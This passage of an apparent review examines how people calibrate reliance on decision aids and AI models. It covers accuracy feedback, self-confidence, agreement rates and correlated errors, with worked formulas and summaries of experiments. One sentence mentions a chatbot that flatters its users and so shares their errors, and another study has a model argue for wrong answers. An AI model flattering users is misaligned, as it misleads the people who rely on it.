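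Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who chose it once and those who chose it twice. Self-confidence differed across all three groups and was highest among those who never chose the alert. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed across all three groups and was far larger among those who never chose the alert. Patton collected the ratings after each choice to avoid influencing it, so some students may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.

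Students who first did the task by hand later chose the alert more often than students who started with it. Patton had predicted the opposite, expecting early familiarity with the automation to encourage its use. Perhaps people who begin by hand learn how hard the task is before they learn how the alert helps.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People can learn about an aid's capability from a published figure or from watching it work. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) compared the two in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 dates, a feedback screen showed how accurate they and the model had been.

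The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers gave some no figure for the model's accuracy and told the rest that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same predictions, which were right in 80% of the first 20 cases. Before receiving feedback, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch fraction before feedback and 1.4% after it, which was still statistically significant. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

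Two further experiments also varied the model's observed accuracy. In the second experiment, with 757 participants, the model was right in either 55% or all of the first 20 cases, and its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Stated accuracy still had an effect after a perfect record, but no detectable effect after a poor one. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, gave everyone the same predictions in the second half so that observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100% could be compared directly. People switched to the model's predictions more often when it had done better in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy. The stated accuracies were further apart here, at 50% and 90%, and the difference had an effect even after a poor record.

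It can be reasonable to keep using an advertised accuracy figure after seeing the model's actual results, because 20 cases are a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get 14 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in five, so seeing 70% doesn't show that the true accuracy is below 80%. A figure from a large test deserves some weight if the test cases resemble the operator's own. The search coordinator, who might see five suggestions in a week, would have even more reason to want such a figure.

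In the first experiment, the average switch fraction rose after the feedback in all ten groups, clearly in seven. It rose even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then found that it had scored 80%. If these participants had been comparing the model with its advertised accuracy, they should have relied on it less. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared it with themselves instead. Only 3.4% of participants had scored at least as well as the model, so nearly everyone learned from the feedback that it was better at the task than they were.

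A smaller group supports this reading. These participants had read a stated accuracy of 60% and scored between 60% and 80% themselves, above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. Their switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points among the 75 without a bonus and by 11 points among the 71 with one. In the one exception, from the second experiment, people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% and then observed 55% did not rely on the model more, even if they scored below 55% themselves. The analysis was exploratory, and because every participant received feedback, familiarity or fatigue may have contributed to the general rise. Still, the results fit the rule that an operator should compare the aid's accuracy with their own chance of being right.

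Yin and colleagues therefore suggest having people try the task alone before they use a model, so that they can judge their own ability. Patton's students who started by hand behaved in line with this advice.

Operators can estimate an aid's capability accurately and still use it poorly. Patton describes probability matching, in which operators follow a system about as often as it is right. This wastes much of the aid's value, even though it looks like good calibration. Suppose an aid choosing between two options is right 80% of the time. An operator with no other information who accepts its suggestion in a random 80% of cases, and picks the other option in the rest, will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% for someone who always follows it. More often, according to Patton, people underestimate a system's reliability and follow it less often than it is right,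 though they do use an 80% system more than a 60% one.

### Misjudging one's own competence

Operators can misjudge their own accuracy just as badly as the aid's. An operator who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 85% will reject every contrary suggestion from an aid that is right 80% of the time, even if they know the aid's accuracy exactly. They will get 70 answers in a hundred right, when following the aid would have given them 80.

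Self-confidence doesn't track performance closely. In Patton's warehouse experiment, harder package codes lowered the share of trucks that students dispatched on time from 63% to 57%, but their confidence in dispatching by hand hardly changed, from 6.55 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale. About as many students chose the alert in the hard condition as in the easy one. An earlier experiment by Victor Riley, which Patton reviews, found no correlation between how well people did a task by hand and how much they used automation, although their self-confidence influenced how much they used it. If people act on what they believe about their own skill, an unnoticed drop in performance won't lead them to accept help.

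He and colleagues found that people with an inflated view of their own score switched less often, and they also tried to correct such views. About half of the participants took a four-question tutorial between the two sets of six logic questions. It showed them the right answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Among the 87 who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

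Better self-knowledge did not reliably improve reliance. The 50 people who had overestimated themselves improved a little. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, their rate of accepting corrections (RAIR) from 0.24 to 0.36, and their rate of keeping right first answers (RSR) from 0.29 to 0.52, though none of these gains met the researchers' strict threshold. The 37 who had underestimated themselves got much worse, with accuracy falling from 73% to 55% and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial taught this group that they were better than they had thought, which gave them an illusion of superiority over the AI.

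If that explanation were right, people who felt superior to the aid should have switched to its answers less often, but the group's switch fraction barely changed, from 47% before to 48% after. Chance could explain the result more simply. People who score higher than they expected on six questions have often been lucky, and those who score lower have often been unlucky, so both groups' scores would tend to move back towards the average on the next six even without a tutorial. The researchers found no significant difference on the second set between everyone who took the tutorial and everyone who did not.

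The tutorial also gave participants information about the aid, whose advice was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, compared with two of six in each main set. Such feedback is hard to limit to the operator's own performance, because it also shows where the aid went wrong.

### What an error does to perceived capability

Most operators never see an aid's overall results, so they judge it by the successes and failures they notice, and the failures seem to influence them more. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid that identified faults in a supervisory control task, and varied how long it worked properly before it failed and whether participants experienced one failure or two. Failures had stronger effects than correct recommendations on trust, complacency and automation bias.

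This imbalance may be justified. Suppose a coordinator has seen ten suggestions from an aid, nine of them right. One more right suggestion raises its record from 90% to 91%, while a wrong one lowers it to 82%. When people expect a system to do well, they learn more from a failure than from another success. To show that they overreact, a researcher has to find that their opinion falls further than the evidence warrants.

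*The role of trust in automation reliance* comes closer to showing this. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and decided with an aid's help whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After they had seen it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Because this explanation raised trust without making the aid more accurate, it may help people who undervalue a good aid but could do harm where the aid is poor.

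An operator is likely to see such an error early. An aid that is right 80% of the time has a 67% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five suggestions. If the operator stops using it then, they will never see the later suggestions that would have corrected their impression of it.

Operators' reliance depends on the kind of errors an aid makes as well as the number. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann argue that mistakes on easy tasks reduce reliance the most, because an operator who sees the aid fail at something simple assumes that it can't manage anything harder. This is often a fair inference about people, since a colleague who overlooks a bright orange jacket in an open field will probably overlook a grey one among rocks. But software can fail at easy tasks and still do well on harder ones, in which case the inference may lead the operator to reject the more useful aid.

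Suppose an operator faces 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones and, working alone, would get 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones right. Two aids each make 20 errors across the 100 cases, the first only on easy cases and the second only on hard ones.

| | First aid: errs only on easy cases | Second aid: errs only on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy on easy cases | 60% | 100% |
| Aid's accuracy on hard cases | 100% | 60% |
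| Best policy for the operator | Keep own choice on easy cases, follow on hard ones | Follow on all cases |
| Right answers in 100 | 45 + 50 = 95 | 50 + 30 = 80 |

The first aid seems poor, but it is far more useful to an operator who knows when to use it. To benefit, the operator needs to judge the aid separately for each kind of case, which is the specificity of trust that Lee and See describe.

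Errors can also affect opinions of a system that did not make them. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which unmanned ground vehicles searched an office building. In the final experiment, participants worked with two agents at once. They adjusted their trust and reliance to each agent's actual reliability, but when one agent was more reliable than the other, each agent's reliability also biased how participants saw and used the other. The size and direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed the agents were two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots.

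One system's failure can be a good reason to trust another less. If two drones run the same image-recognition software, a failure in one is evidence about the other. The evidence is much weaker if the drones come from different makers, and weaker still if one system is a drone and the other is a program that calculates walking routes. A coordinator who stops trusting the route program because a drone mistook a boulder for a person has generalised too far.

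Ross also found that people were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had just made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same one. This contrasts with a better-known finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, summarised by He and colleagues, that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In a different setting, though, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to predictions they believed came from an algorithm than to those of a human expert. Yin and colleagues note that this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's prediction and their own. An operator with a decision aid faces this last choice, so studies that compare one adviser with another may reveal little about it.

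### When trust and reliance diverge

If reliance depends on the difference between operators' trust in an aid and their confidence in their own judgement, an operator who trusts the aid more than a colleague does can reasonably rely on it less. One coordinator might rate an aid nine out of ten and their own judgement nine and a half, while a less experienced colleague might rate the same aid six and their own judgement four. The colleague has more reason to use the aid, despite trusting it less.

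Patton's review of published correlations is consistent with this. Across the experiments that reported both trust and use, agreement or compliance, the average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour between people. Results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from Muir and Moray, who concluded that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. However, that result is based on six participants, and Patton lists a correlation of −0.16 for another group of six in the same work. Peters and Scharlau's figure of 0.43 is well above the average. Trust had a somewhat clearer relation to monitoring. In the studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31.

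Making a system more reliable tends to raise both trust and reliance, but trust rises more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that in experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual dependence on the automation. Some gap is expected under the rule for disagreements. If an operator is 70% sure and the aid's reliability improves from 75% to 90%, the operator has good reason to trust it more, but should already have been following it.

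High workload can further separate trust in automation from use of it. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. As workload rose, trust in the automation fell. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports that higher workload went with greater use of automation. Seventeen US Army aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. They were more likely to follow the prompt when they had rated their workload as higher. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it.

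An operator who is steering, listening to the radio and balancing fuel tanks has less attention for each task, and so is less likely to get any one of them right. A comparison of the operator's own capability with the automation's can then favour the automation, even if its perceived capability has stayed the same or fallen. The operator may also have no time to make the comparison.

Yet people do not always use the system more when the work is harder. Patton's first experiment found no such effect. In the second, participants had to identify hostile ships, and use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the third, Patton changed how difficult the task seemed without changing its actual difficulty, and perceived workload influenced use. This fits the earlier finding about self-confidence, since in both cases people responded to the difficulty they felt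 rather than the difficulty reflected in their scores.

The aviators' use of automation also depended on the task. Unprompted, they turned it on for managing resources in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking a target in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for monitoring the system's gauges in 24. The first two tasks need continuous adjustment, which may make people more willing to hand them over. There was no detectable difference in how much the aviators used automation that was 70% reliable and automation that was 90% reliable. With 17 people and trials of about five minutes, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the aviators may not have had time to notice which version they were using.

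A system that infers trust from behaviour could therefore misread an operator under pressure. If the search coordinator starts accepting every suggested sector after nightfall, when six teams are calling in, logged reliance will rise. But the coordinator's opinion of the aid may not have improved since the afternoon, and they may go back to overruling it once the radio is quiet.

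## How does agreement with the operator's own choice affect reliance?

Operators usually find out whether a decision aid agrees with them long before they find out whether it was right. A search coordinator who decides to search a wooded slope learns within seconds whether the aid would have chosen it too, but may wait days to learn where the lost person was. Until then, the coordinator can judge the aid by how often its suggestions match their own choices. This method is sound under some conditions but favours the worse aid under others.

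### What an agreement rate reveals about accuracy

Good judges of the same question tend to agree, because each of them often arrives at the right answer. For two options and independent errors, the formula given earlier for coincidental agreement, with a for the operator's accuracy and b for the aid's, is

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a choice has two options and errors are independent, an operator who is right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 80% of the time are expected to agree 62% of the time. As long as the operator does better than chance, a more accurate aid will agree with them more often, so independent aids can be ranked by accuracy using their agreement rates.

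The agreement rate is a poor estimate of accuracy, however. An operator who equated the two would believe that this aid was right 62% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that this method underrates any advisor unless the person using it is always right. The shortfall is (1 − a)(2b − 1), where a is the operator's accuracy and b is the aid's, or 18 percentage points here. At 62%, the aid would seem less accurate than the operator, who would wrongly keep every first choice. An independent aid can never agree with an operator more often than the operator is right, so anyone who equates agreement with accuracy will never find such an aid better than themselves.

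Operators who know their own accuracy can correct for this by solving the formula for b:

b = [agreement rate − (1 − a)] ÷ (2a − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.62 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40 = 0.80, the aid's true accuracy. An operator who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90% will get (0.62 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.65 and still underrate the aid.

The correction also needs many cases. For an operator who is right 70% of the time, a ten-point increase in the aid's accuracy raises the agreement rate by only four points. After 20 suggestions, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 11 points, which becomes 27 points in the estimate of the aid's accuracy, b. An operator who is guessing will agree with any independent aid half the time, however good it is, and so can't learn anything about its accuracy from agreement.

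Operators can learn more about the aid from each case by considering how sure they were of their own answer, a method that Pescetelli and Yeung call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If the operator is 95% sure and the aid agrees, the aid is probably right too, so the operator credits it with 0.95 of a right answer. If the aid disagrees, the credit is 0.05. When the operator is only 55% sure, the credit is 0.55 for agreement and 0.45 for disagreement, so the operator learns little about the aid either way.

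Suppose a coordinator chooses between two sectors ten times and is 95% sure in five cases and 55% sure in the other five. Two aids each agree with the coordinator in eight cases. The first aid disagrees in two cases where the coordinator is 95% sure, and its total credit is 5.7. The second disagrees in two cases where the coordinator is 55% sure, and its total credit is 7.3. The coordinator therefore has reason to think better of the second aid, even though the agreement rates are the same, provided that the coordinator is right 95% of the time when 95% sure.

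### When the aid shares the operator's errors

These calculations assume that the operator and the aid make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that an aid repeats the operator's choice 83% of the time, whether or not the choice is right, and otherwise suggests the other option. It is right when it repeats a right choice or contradicts a wrong one. The operator is right 70% of the time, so this happens in 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 63% of cases. An operator who equates agreement with accuracy will think the aid is right 83% of the time. They will prefer it to their own judgement, which is more accurate, and to the independent aid, which is more accurate still but agrees with them only 62% of the time.

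Agreement from the copying aid also gives no evidence that the operator is right, because the aid agrees equally often with right and wrong choices. The operator's chance of being right stays at 70%. Agreement from the independent aid raises that chance to 90%, because the operator and the aid are both right in 56 of every 62 cases where they agree.

The agreement rate can reveal that the aid is copying. An independent aid can't agree with an operator more often than the operator is right, so an agreement rate well above the operator's own accuracy means that their answers are linked. Here, solving the formula for b with an agreement rate of 83% gives an impossible accuracy of 133%. But operators can only notice this if they know how accurate they are, and those who think they are right 90% of the time won't find 83% agreement suspicious.

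An aid can make the same errors as its operator without copying anyone. A developer might train it on the operator's past decisions, or the aid and the operator might both use a map showing a footbridge that no longer exists. A chatbot that flatters its users would also share their errors. Pescetelli and Yeung mention shared news sources, social circles and habits of reasoning as causes of correlated errors between people, and think such correlations are common outside the laboratory.

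### Learning about advisors without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people judge advisors in this way. In their first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which held more, and rated their confidence. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. One of four virtual advisors, each with a photograph and a voice, then gave an opinion, and the participant answered again. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was well calibrated and always right when it expressed certainty, while the other's stated certainty was unrelated to its accuracy. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others received only an overall score after each block of trials, so they could not tell from feedback which advisor was better.

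The advisors' answers were independent of the participants', so the agreement formula applies. It predicts that participants would match the more accurate advisors about 62% of the time and the less accurate ones about 54%, a difference of eight matches in the hundred times they met each advisor. Despite this small difference, participants as a whole rated the more accurate advisors as more competent and were more influenced by them. The feedback made no detectable difference.

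The evidence is weaker for the 23 people without feedback taken alone. They rated the more accurate advisors higher on average, but neither this effect (p = .07) nor the effect of calibration was significant. Accuracy and calibration did both significantly affect influence, measured as the shift in a participant's confidence towards the advice. People without feedback thus acted on a difference between advisors that did not clearly show in their ratings.

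In the second experiment, 46 new participants did the same task with advisors whose answers depended on the participants' own. Pescetelli and Yeung could set accuracy and agreement separately by controlling how often each advisor agreed with right and wrong first answers. The table gives the expected counts for 100 decisions by someone who is right in 70 of them.

| Advisor's accuracy | Agreement rate | Wrong first answers contradicted (of 30) | Right first answers contradicted (of 70) |
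|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 15 | 5 |
| 80% | 60% | 25 | 15 |
| 60% | 80% | 5 | 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 15 | 25 |

The advisor in the third row shares most of the participant's mistakes. It agrees as often as the advisor in the first row, but following it in every disagreement would replace 15 right answers with wrong ones and correct only five mistakes.

Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisors as more competent and did not detectably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. The next table shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings and influence each advisor property explained.

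| | Advisor's accuracy | Advisor's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated competence, with feedback | 20% | 6% |
| Rated competence, without feedback | no detectable effect | 18% |
| Influence, with feedback | 6% | 1% |
| Influence, without feedback | 2% | 6% |

Pescetelli and Yeung conclude from the 2% in the last row that people without feedback still had some sense of accuracy. This result is borderline (p = .05). They count it as significant, but in the first experiment they treated an almost identical statistic, for calibration, as falling short of significance.

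Participants who had feedback on every decision also favoured the advisor that agreed with them more, even though they could have learned that the two advisors were equally accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people value agreement for its own sake.

Advisors who often agreed with participants also had more influence in the trials where they disagreed. Participants had apparently formed an opinion of each advisor and carried it from one decision to the next, rather than simply discounting whatever contradicted them at the time. An aid that often agrees with an operator could therefore be more likely to change the operator's mind when it disagrees.

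The third experiment, which analysed data from 48 people, tested whether participants' confidence matters. Its three advisors were all right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often. They differed only in when they agreed with correct answers. A "bias-sharing" advisor agreed with 80% of the correct answers participants were very sure of and 60% of those they were unsure of. An "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed with 70% regardless of confidence. A participant who only counted agreements could not tell the advisors apart, but one who weighted agreements by confidence would favour the bias-sharing advisor.

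Participants without feedback did rate the bias-sharing advisor highest, and it influenced them most. It scored significantly higher than the unbiased advisor on both measures, but not the anti-bias advisor (p = .07 on a one-sided test for both ratings and influence). The heuristic also implies that the anti-bias advisor should have come last, but it did not. The experiment therefore supports some role for confidence but does not confirm the whole account. With feedback, participants rated the anti-bias advisor highest and the bias-sharing one lowest. This makes sense if they wanted help, since support for a right answer is more useful when someone is unsure than when they are already certain.

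Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of agents who used confidence-weighted agreement to learn whom to trust. Half leaned towards one answer and half towards the other, and the two halves were equally accurate. Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their leaning. If they also chose advisors according to trust, their leanings persisted. Agents who consulted others at random soon lost their leanings, as did agents who received feedback.

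### Choosing whom to ask

Agreement may also affect which aid an operator consults when several are available. In *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery, participants got to know two advisors in the dot task without feedback, then chose between them on each trial. Both advisors were right 71% of the time, but one agreed with participants in 77% of cases and the other in 52%. The 50 participants chose the one that agreed more often 61% of the time. In a similar experiment, with advisors who were right 80% and 60% of the time, participants chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. Both preferences were weaker than the tendency to pick the advisor at the top of the screen, which participants did about 65% of the time.

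The preference for accurate advisors did not carry over to a harder task, in which 62 people judged whether historical events happened before or after a given date. People who had received feedback chose the more accurate advisor 67% of the time, while those without feedback chose it 45% of the time, a rate that chance could explain.

Jaquiery attributes the difference to the difficulty of the dates, and the agreement formula shows why difficulty would matter. These participants were right only about 60% of the time alone, so they would agree with an advisor who was right 80% of the time in 56% of cases, and with one who was right 59% of the time in 52% of cases. Over the 14 questions that participants answered with each advisor, the difference is about half a match, which hardly anyone could have noticed. The result with feedback is less certain than it looks, though, because the more accurate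 advisor always appeared at the top of the screen in this task.

### Agreement with a machine-learning model

The advisors in the dot task had human faces and voices. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested the effect of agreement with a machine-learning model instead, using the speed-dating task from Yin's earlier work on stated accuracy. A pilot study with 315 people showed which dates most people felt sure about, what they usually predicted, and whether they were right. Lu and Yin used these results to prepare the model's predictions in advance, so that they could set how often the model agreed with most participants.

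The first experiment had 301 participants, who never learned how accurate they or the model had been. In the first phase, they judged 20 dates that people tend to feel sure about. The model matched the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, and individual participants agreed with it on an average of 45%, 67% and 90% of them, respectively.

The model was right on 14 of the 20 dates in all three versions. The majority was also right on 14, so the version that always matched the majority was wrong on the same six dates. The version that matched it on only eight dates was right on those six but wrong on six others.

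In the second phase, everyone judged the same ten dates, which people tend to feel unsure about, and saw the same predictions from the model, so any difference in reliance between the groups must have come from what they saw in the first phase. The more the model had agreed with people in the first phase, the more they relied on it in the second, as measured by both agreement fraction (p = .027) and switch fraction (p = .006). Between the lowest and highest levels of agreement, the agreement fraction differed by 0.34 standard deviations. The switch fraction differed by 0.49, which means the average person in the highest-agreement group switched more often than about 69% of the lowest-agreement group.

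Reliance also increased on dates where the model was wrong, so participants had not become better at recognising good predictions. They also thought the model that agreed with them was more accurate, reliable and understandable. In the first phase, the model they relied on most had given them only answers that most people would have reached alone.

#### Revealing the model's accuracy

The second experiment, with 466 participants, added a screen between the phases showing the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates. The accuracy was 50% or 80%, and the model matched the majority on 50% or 80% of the dates. Participants now relied more on the more accurate model, by 0.39 standard deviations in agreement fraction and 0.32 in switch fraction (p < .001 for both). The level of agreement had no significant effect of its own.

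The effect of agreement on switching depended on the model's accuracy (p = .029). Agreement made little difference when the model had scored 50%. When the model had scored 80%, people who had agreed with it more seemed to switch to its predictions less, although this difference was not significant by itself (p = .166). They still rated the agreeing model as more competent and reliable.

Lu and Yin suggest that the feedback led people to reconsider their own ability. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a model and then finds that it was right 80% of the time has reason to doubt their own judgement. The agreement formula supports this explanation, because once the model's accuracy b is known, agreement becomes evidence about the person's accuracy a. If the model is right 80% of the time and agrees with someone half of the time, then under independence the person is right half of the time, which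 is no better than chance. If it agrees with them 80% of the time, the formula implies that they are always right and don't need the model. Both conclusions would have been wrong here, since the majority was right on 70% of the dates in every group. But people who drew them would rely most on an accurate model that had often contradicted them.

#### Sure and unsure agreement

In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how sure people were when the model agreed or disagreed with them. The first phase now had 12 dates, and nobody received feedback. The model matched the majority on eight dates and contradicted it on four. Depending on the group, six of the eight matches were on dates that people tend to feel sure about or on dates they tend to feel unsure about. The four contradictions varied in the same way, which gave four groups.

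The researchers expected people to rely on the model more if they had agreed with it when sure of their own choice, and less if they had disagreed with it when sure. Neither effect appeared consistently, because the two interacted (p = .027 for agreement fraction and .006 for switch fraction). Among people who had mostly agreed with the model when sure, those who had also disagreed with it when sure relied on it less than those who had disagreed when unsure, by just under 0.3 standard deviations on both measures. Among people who had mostly agreed with the model when unsure, it made no detectable difference whether they had been sure or unsure when they disagreed.

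Lu and Yin propose that people who are sure of their answer treat a model's contradiction of it as an obvious mistake. People who were mostly unsure may have been less ready to blame the model. Those who had agreed with the model on uncertain dates rated it as less accurate, but they also rated themselves as less accurate. The difference between the two ratings followed the same pattern as reliance, as it should if people compare the model's capability with their own.

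This experiment is less conclusive than the first. The four groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin dropped everyone who had agreed with it on more than eight dates, leaving 308 of 402 participants. This evened out the agreement rates, but because it excluded people based on answers they gave after being assigned to groups, the groups may then have differed in other ways that affected their reliance.

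### Agreement also makes people surer of themselves

When an aid's suggestion matches the operator's own choice, the match can make the operator see the aid as more capable, which should increase reliance. It can also make the operator more confident in their own answers, which should reduce reliance, so the total effect could be small.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found largely the same pattern. Its 493 participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. The researchers had trained two models that were equally accurate overall but gave different predictions in some cases. In these hard cases, they chose which model's prediction to show so that the algorithm agreed with a participant one, five or nine times out of ten. Because every prediction came from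 a real model, they could truthfully tell participants that the algorithm was well calibrated.

Earlier agreement had no detectable effect on the agreement fraction in the next 15 cases. Among people given no feedback on outcomes, those with five earlier matches switched nine percentage points more often than those with one, though the evidence was weak (p < .07, one-sided). The increase was significant on the difficult cases. Nine matches did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people who nearly always agreed with the algorithm found it redundant.

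Agreement had a clearer effect on confidence. Without feedback, going from one match to five raised participants' confidence in their own predictions by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and going from five to nine raised it by perhaps another 0.17. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. Feedback also reduced reliance overall, and in the low-agreement group the agreement fraction fell from 76% to 66%.

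Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may respond to agreement from other people but not from algorithms. Their choice of cases is another possible explanation. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so the algorithm's agreement or disagreement with them on those cases was almost no evidence of how accurate it was. Lu and Yin's first experiment used cases in which people felt sure, where confidence-weighting predicts a larger effect. If the choice of cases is the reason, participants in the rearrest task were right not to think much better of an algorithm that agreed with them, though they had no good reason to think better of themselves either.

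*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people scrutinized an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. For example, a coordinator who has picked the same wooded slope as the aid may not ask why the aid chose it, even if the choice was based on an outdated map.

### A system that matches people three times out of four

Some researchers use agreement to make a simulated system appear reliable. Van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, describe an experiment in which 34 people had up to two seconds to judge whether a face was a real photograph or computer-generated. They then saw a verdict that they believed came from an AI. Regardless of the picture, this verdict matched the participant's answer in 75% of trials and contradicted it in the rest. Participants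 rated the AI's reliability after every 28 trials, 20 times in total.

For a participant who was right 70% of the time, such a system would be right in 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of cases. The ratings rose and fell considerably over the session. Van der Meer and colleagues modelled each person's rating as a distribution over ten levels that shifted up after each match and down after each mismatch. With parameters fitted to each person, the model predicted the ratings reasonably well.

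This fits the idea that people judge a system by whether it agrees with them, but tests it only weakly. Everyone had the same agreement rate, so the experiment can't show that a higher one would have raised the ratings. Participants also rated the AI's reliability, which is not the same as relying on it. *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*, the first report on the experiment, also includes recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In the one participant whose results it presents, the response about 0.4 seconds after the AI's verdict appeared was larger for mismatches than for matches.

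### When people are confidently wrong

Judging an aid by whether it agrees with one's confident answers works only if those answers are usually right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which they were not. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The first four discussions covered the two right answers and the two wrong answers that each participant was most confident about.

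The researchers assigned the model a position to argue for. A helpful version always supported the right answer, so it agreed with the participant's two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones. An unhelpful version did the reverse. Both versions therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, always on questions where the participant felt sure. Counting matches, whether or not they were weighted by confidence, could not distinguish the two versions.

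In a fifth discussion, the model always argued against the participant's answer. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each discussion went along with the helpful model, which had always been right, 67% of the time and with the unhelpful one, which had always been wrong, 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants relied on the unhelpful model at least as much as on the helpful one. Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, and 61% of those with the unhelpful model adopted its answer even though feedback had shown it to be wrong four times.

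These results are compatible with the finding that people can learn about advisors without feedback. In the dot task, participants were right more often than not, and presumably more often when they felt sure, so agreement gave them some information about the advisor. Jones and colleagues removed that information by choosing equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers. People then had little else to judge by, even though they could question the model and read its arguments.

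People also respond to agreement between several outputs of one system. Participants in the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* saw the separate results that an AI had drawn from different kinds of input. They followed its advice more when those results agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases. The paper notes that such outputs may come from the same underlying model and so provide no independent support.

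### When an operator should take agreement as evidence

A search coordinator could often learn more from agreement than the participants in these experiments could, because a search usually has more than two sectors. If two parties are both wrong about a two-option question, they must agree, but if they are both wrong about ten sectors, they will usually pick different ones. Suppose the coordinator is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong sectors. When they agree about ten sectors, they are both right about 99% of the time, compared with 90% in the two-option task. With ten sectors, even a coordinator who is right only half of the time could learn something about the aid from how often it agrees.

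Shared information can undo this advantage. If the coordinator and the aid both start from a witness report that puts the lost person on the wrong side of a ridge, they may choose the same wrong sector regardless of how many sectors there are. Before taking a match as confirmation, the coordinator would need to know whether the aid used the same report, whether its developers trained it on earlier decisions by the same team, and whether it had access to the coordinator's choice when it made its suggestion. The coordinator cannot learn any of this from the matches alone, unless the two agree more often than the coordinator's own accuracy would allow.

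A better check is for the coordinator to go back over past searches with known outcomes, making a choice in each case before seeing the aid's suggestion and the result. An aid that contradicted many of the coordinator's mistakes and few of their right choices is worth having even if its agreement rate is low. The check would also show how often the coordinator is right when sure, which they need to know to interpret agreement in a live search. The people in these experiments were mostly students and online workers who were new to the task, and few had such a record of their own accuracy. Air traffic controllers and other professionals may have a better sense of when a disagreement means the system is wrong.

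## Do trained professionals respond in the same way?

Air traffic controllers have far more practice at their task than most participants in laboratory experiments. Much of their work is resolving conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Away from airports, that usually means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Most conflicts have several safe solutions, because the controller can turn either aircraft left or right, or change its speed or altitude. Two controllers can therefore disagree about how to resolve a conflict without either being wrong.

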